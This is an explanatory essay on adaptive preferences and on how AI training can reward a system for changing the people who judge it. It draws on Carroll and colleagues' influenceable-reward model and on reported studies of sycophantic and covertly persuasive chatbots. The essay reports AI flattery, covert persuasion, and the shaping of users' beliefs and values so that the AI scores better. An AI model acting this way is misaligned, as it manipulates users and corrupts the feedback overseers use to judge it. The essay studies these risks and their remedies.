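In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so by his own account he has lost nothing. Elster contrasted the fox, who changed his mind without noticing, with people who deliberately train themselves to want less. Elster doubted that a just society could aim simply at satisfying wants formed the way the fox's were.

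Amartya Sen cites a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in southern India who showed no anger about their village's lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to demand better. A satisfaction survey might have recorded that programme as a harm. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that governments should consider what people can do and be, not only how content they are.

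Adapting is often sensible, though. A footballer who is not good enough to turn professional may come to love coaching, and few people would call that a loss. So an analyst who wants to discount adaptive preferences has to decide which ones to discount.

The philosopher L. A. Paul described a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Having a first child can do both. In Paul's best-known example, a person's friends have all become vampires and say they love it. They may be honest, but they are judging vampire life by a vampire's values. Someone deciding whether to join them cannot know beforehand what it is like, and would probably agree with them afterwards.

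### Two selves and two plans

Suppose an AI could advise the worker to stay near the family (plan 1) or to take the distant job (plan 2). Staying would leave the worker's values unchanged, while moving would make the worker care much more about a career.

| Who scores the plans | Plan 1: stay | Plan 2: move |
|---|---|---|
| The worker before the decision | 6 | 3 |
| The worker that moving produces | 6 | 9 |

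The earlier worker would stay, and the later one is glad to have moved. If the company scores each plan by the person it produces, staying earns 6 and moving earns 9, so training favours the advice that changes the worker. The average of both workers' scores is 6 for each plan. If the later worker's opinion has weight $w$ and the earlier worker's has weight $1-w$, moving scores

$$3(1-w) + 9w = 3 + 6w,$$

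which beats 6 only if $w$ is more than one half. The recommendation therefore depends entirely on how much each self counts.

Some of the rise from 3 to 9 may come from learning. If the worker had wrongly expected the city to be unfriendly, a week's visit might have corrected that forecast and made the first score for moving 5 instead of 3. The other four points would come from a change in what the worker cares about. In practice the two are hard to separate because, as Paul argues, living in the city both informs the worker and changes them.

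The same numbers could also describe other cases. A child who hates violin lessons might score giving up at 6 and carrying on at 3, then grow into a musician who scores carrying on at 9. Someone who values evenings with friends might score seeing them at 6 and talking to a chatbot at 3, then come to score the chatbot at 9. Most people would side with the later self about the violin and the earlier self about the chatbot, and since the scores are identical, they must be basing that difference on something else.

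They might point to how each change came about, as Elster does when he contrasts the fox with people who train themselves. Researchers can establish whether an AI lied, hid information or encouraged someone to drop their friends. But somebody still has to decide which ways of changing a person are acceptable. Pressure, for example, may be acceptable when parents make a child practise the violin.

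### When changing the user pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what such scores would encourage an AI to do. In the usual mathematics of training, one fixed reward function scores everything the AI does. In their version the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, the person's current state of mind, and the AI's actions can alter $\theta$. If the person at the end judges the whole history, the total is

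$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $a_t$ is the AI's action at step $t$, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations before and after it, and $\theta_H$ is the person's state of mind after the last of $H$ steps.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores every later one at +100. If Bob rates each item as it arrives, the total after $n$ items is $-100 + 100(n-1)$, which is positive from the third item onwards. If only Bob's final judgment counts, the total is positive after one item, because he now approves of that one too.

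Relying on the earlier self has its own problems. If Bob already believes the theories when the company records his preferences, the AI does best by keeping him a believer, and by winning him back if he starts to doubt. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because a believer would renew the request. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that follows this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and goes on encouraging him after he finds he hates it.

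Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the AI should often do nothing. They regard standard RLHF as similar to judging by the preferences a person ends up with, because raters compare answers after reading them. Hindsight feedback gives the AI's influence more time to take effect before anyone gives a rating.

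Bob is an invented case with convenient numbers. The case shows that a company could unintentionally reward an AI for changing the people who judge it, but it doesn't show how much current systems change real people.

### Flattery and the people who rate it

The final version of Cheng and colleagues' study of flattering AI, published in *Science* in March 2026, adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. It also reports that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

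Two of the experiments used invented disputes, and in the other people chatted with an AI about a real conflict of their own.

| Effect of flattering replies, compared with critical ones | Invented disputes | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones. Yet participants rated the flattering replies higher and trusted the AI more. In the first invented-dispute experiment and in the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering AI again. Some called it "objective" or "fair".

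This matters for hindsight feedback because Anderson and colleagues want to train AI to reduce regret. Flattery that convinces people they were right could lower the regret they report without improving their relationships. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, since they questioned people straight after one conversation. Someone who later lost a friend over the quarrel might still realise that the AI was wrong. The researchers also left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as support. Without one, part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

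*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, randomly assigned to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters, many about a questionable plan such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

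At the end, the flattering group rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups had spent about the same amount of time with other people. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The researchers estimate that this narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but they randomised only the AI and not the gap, so the estimate is less certain than the drop itself.

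Effortless understanding from an AI may have raised the standard by which people judged their friends. This seems likelier than flattery turning people against their friends, because a separate experiment with 1,099 people found no sign that one flattering conversation made them blame others more. The drop is small, and the study found no difference in emotional well-being between the types of AI. Still, it shows how using a product can change the way people evaluate it. If a company asked these users whether its AI or their friends gave better support, the AI would do well partly because it had made the friends seem worse.

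Letting users choose does not solve this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people briefly try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. This suggests that many users would not take up the option Anderson and colleagues propose, which is to ask for an AI that challenges them.

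### Who comes to regret a conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which carried a moderate or severe risk.

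In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have happened already. In about one in 2,000 conversations, the user had adopted a false belief and, in many cases, acted on it. In about one in 5,500, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. Many of these users regretted it at once, and some made remarks like "it wasn't me".

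The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms | Higher |
| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had adopted a value judgment that was not their own | Much lower |
| User had acted against their own values | Much lower |

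People who had sent a message they disliked could see that something had gone wrong. Most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy against them kept believing it, and such conversations received above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or lost money. A company that trained its AI to avoid regret would get little warning about these beliefs, though it would get some about the messages.

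The low ratings in the last two rows are partly due to the method. Researchers often identified these harms by the user's expressed regret, which favored unhappy users and missed those who were content with their changed values. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment from the AI. They warn against concluding that this never happens, because they could see only one conversation at a time and people sometimes take years to notice that they have lost their sense of self in a relationship.

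The ratings also come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers. A Claude model classified the conversations, so the judge was not fully independent either, although more than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The definition also requires a view about which values are really the user's own. A user who asks Claude for moral guidance may be giving up their judgment, or using it as someone does when they decide to trust a priest.

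### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that not every AI can slowly change its users, although these studies might suggest otherwise. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

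Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Similarly, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models told to argue for one side changed people's views, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared outside them.

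This result supports relying on later judges, whose verdicts would be worth little if an AI could quietly change their opinions in everyday use. On the policy tested, it could not. But personal advice differs from the experiment in two ways. People who ask an AI whether to move house or leave a partner start the conversation themselves and want to hear an argument, which is closer to the open condition. The covert chatbot also argued against people's views, whereas a flattering AI reinforces them and so meets less resistance.

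When people do engage, AI is very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when they chose their topics and prepared in advance. It was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real charity donations. Its advantage seemed to come from how much information it could supply quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

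### Finding a judge the AI has not shaped

The simplest remedy is to wait until the AI's influence wears off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If a conversation shifted a judge's opinion by 10 points, the judge would still be about 4 points from their old view a month later. Waiting therefore helps with a single conversation, but people who use an AI every day never go a month without it.

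A company could instead ask people who have never used the system to judge it. Anderson and colleagues mention reports of people who became absorbed in delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. Relatives who read the conversations afterwards noticed that the user had taken ordinary supportive remarks as confirmation. Outsiders can see this because they don't share the belief. But AI can persuade them too, so they would do better to look at what happened to the user than at the AI's account of it. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies had the same effect on people's judgments whether they were told a human or an AI had written them, so knowing the source is little protection.

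Outsiders are a weaker check when the dispute is about values. Someone who has never left home may call the worker's new life empty, just as a person who dislikes children may pity a new parent. Paul would say that both lack the experience needed to judge. People who avoid AI may also have unusual values, and they will become harder to find as more people use it. Choosing outsiders means deciding that independence from the AI matters more than first-hand knowledge, and that a stranger's values may override the user's.

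A comparison group can reveal how an AI affects people's judgments without overriding anyone's. By assigning people at random, Ibrahim and colleagues could show that flattering AI had changed how people judged their social lives, which no single user could have told them. A survey of users alone would have found a group fairly satisfied with their friends. But the comparison does not show whether the flattered group's rating of 5.51 or the neutral group's 5.70 is the better judgment. Perhaps the neutral group was too easily pleased. The lower rating might even come partly from scale shift, if the flattering AI changed how people used the numbers.

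The company could go further and judge the AI by the values people would have had without it, which is one of the rules Carroll and colleagues consider. This removes the direct reward for changing people, but it makes life without the AI the standard. That suits a shopping assistant better than a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which is meant to help people change. If a tutor taught a child to love poetry, for example, the rule would give the tutor no credit, because the child would not otherwise have come to value poetry.

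Another remedy is to ask both the earlier and the later self, and to act only when they agree. Carroll and colleagues define a strict version. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is how well the AI's behaviour $\pi$ turns out by the standards of state of mind $\theta$, the AI may follow $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ means doing nothing and $\theta$ covers every state of mind that the person could reach. Suppose that without the AI the worker would stay at home. Advice to move fails the test, because the earlier worker scores moving at 3 and staying at 6. Advice to spend six months in the city before deciding would pass if the earlier worker scored it at 7 and the later one at 8.

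Agreement between the two selves is good evidence that the advice did not succeed merely by changing its judge. But the rule gives every self a veto, including selves whose judgment few people would want to follow. Bob the believer could block an AI that would leave him better informed. A woman who thinks that wives must put up with violence could block advice that would later change her mind. The rule protects people from an AI's influence by favouring whatever influenced them before, and Nussbaum would say that poverty and custom shaped this woman's values much as an AI might shape someone else's.

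People could also say in advance which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Refusing would respect the plan she made when she was worried about her health, but it would override what she wants now that she is hungry and may have reconsidered. Alice could have added an instruction about what to do if she changed her mind, but she could change her mind about that instruction too.
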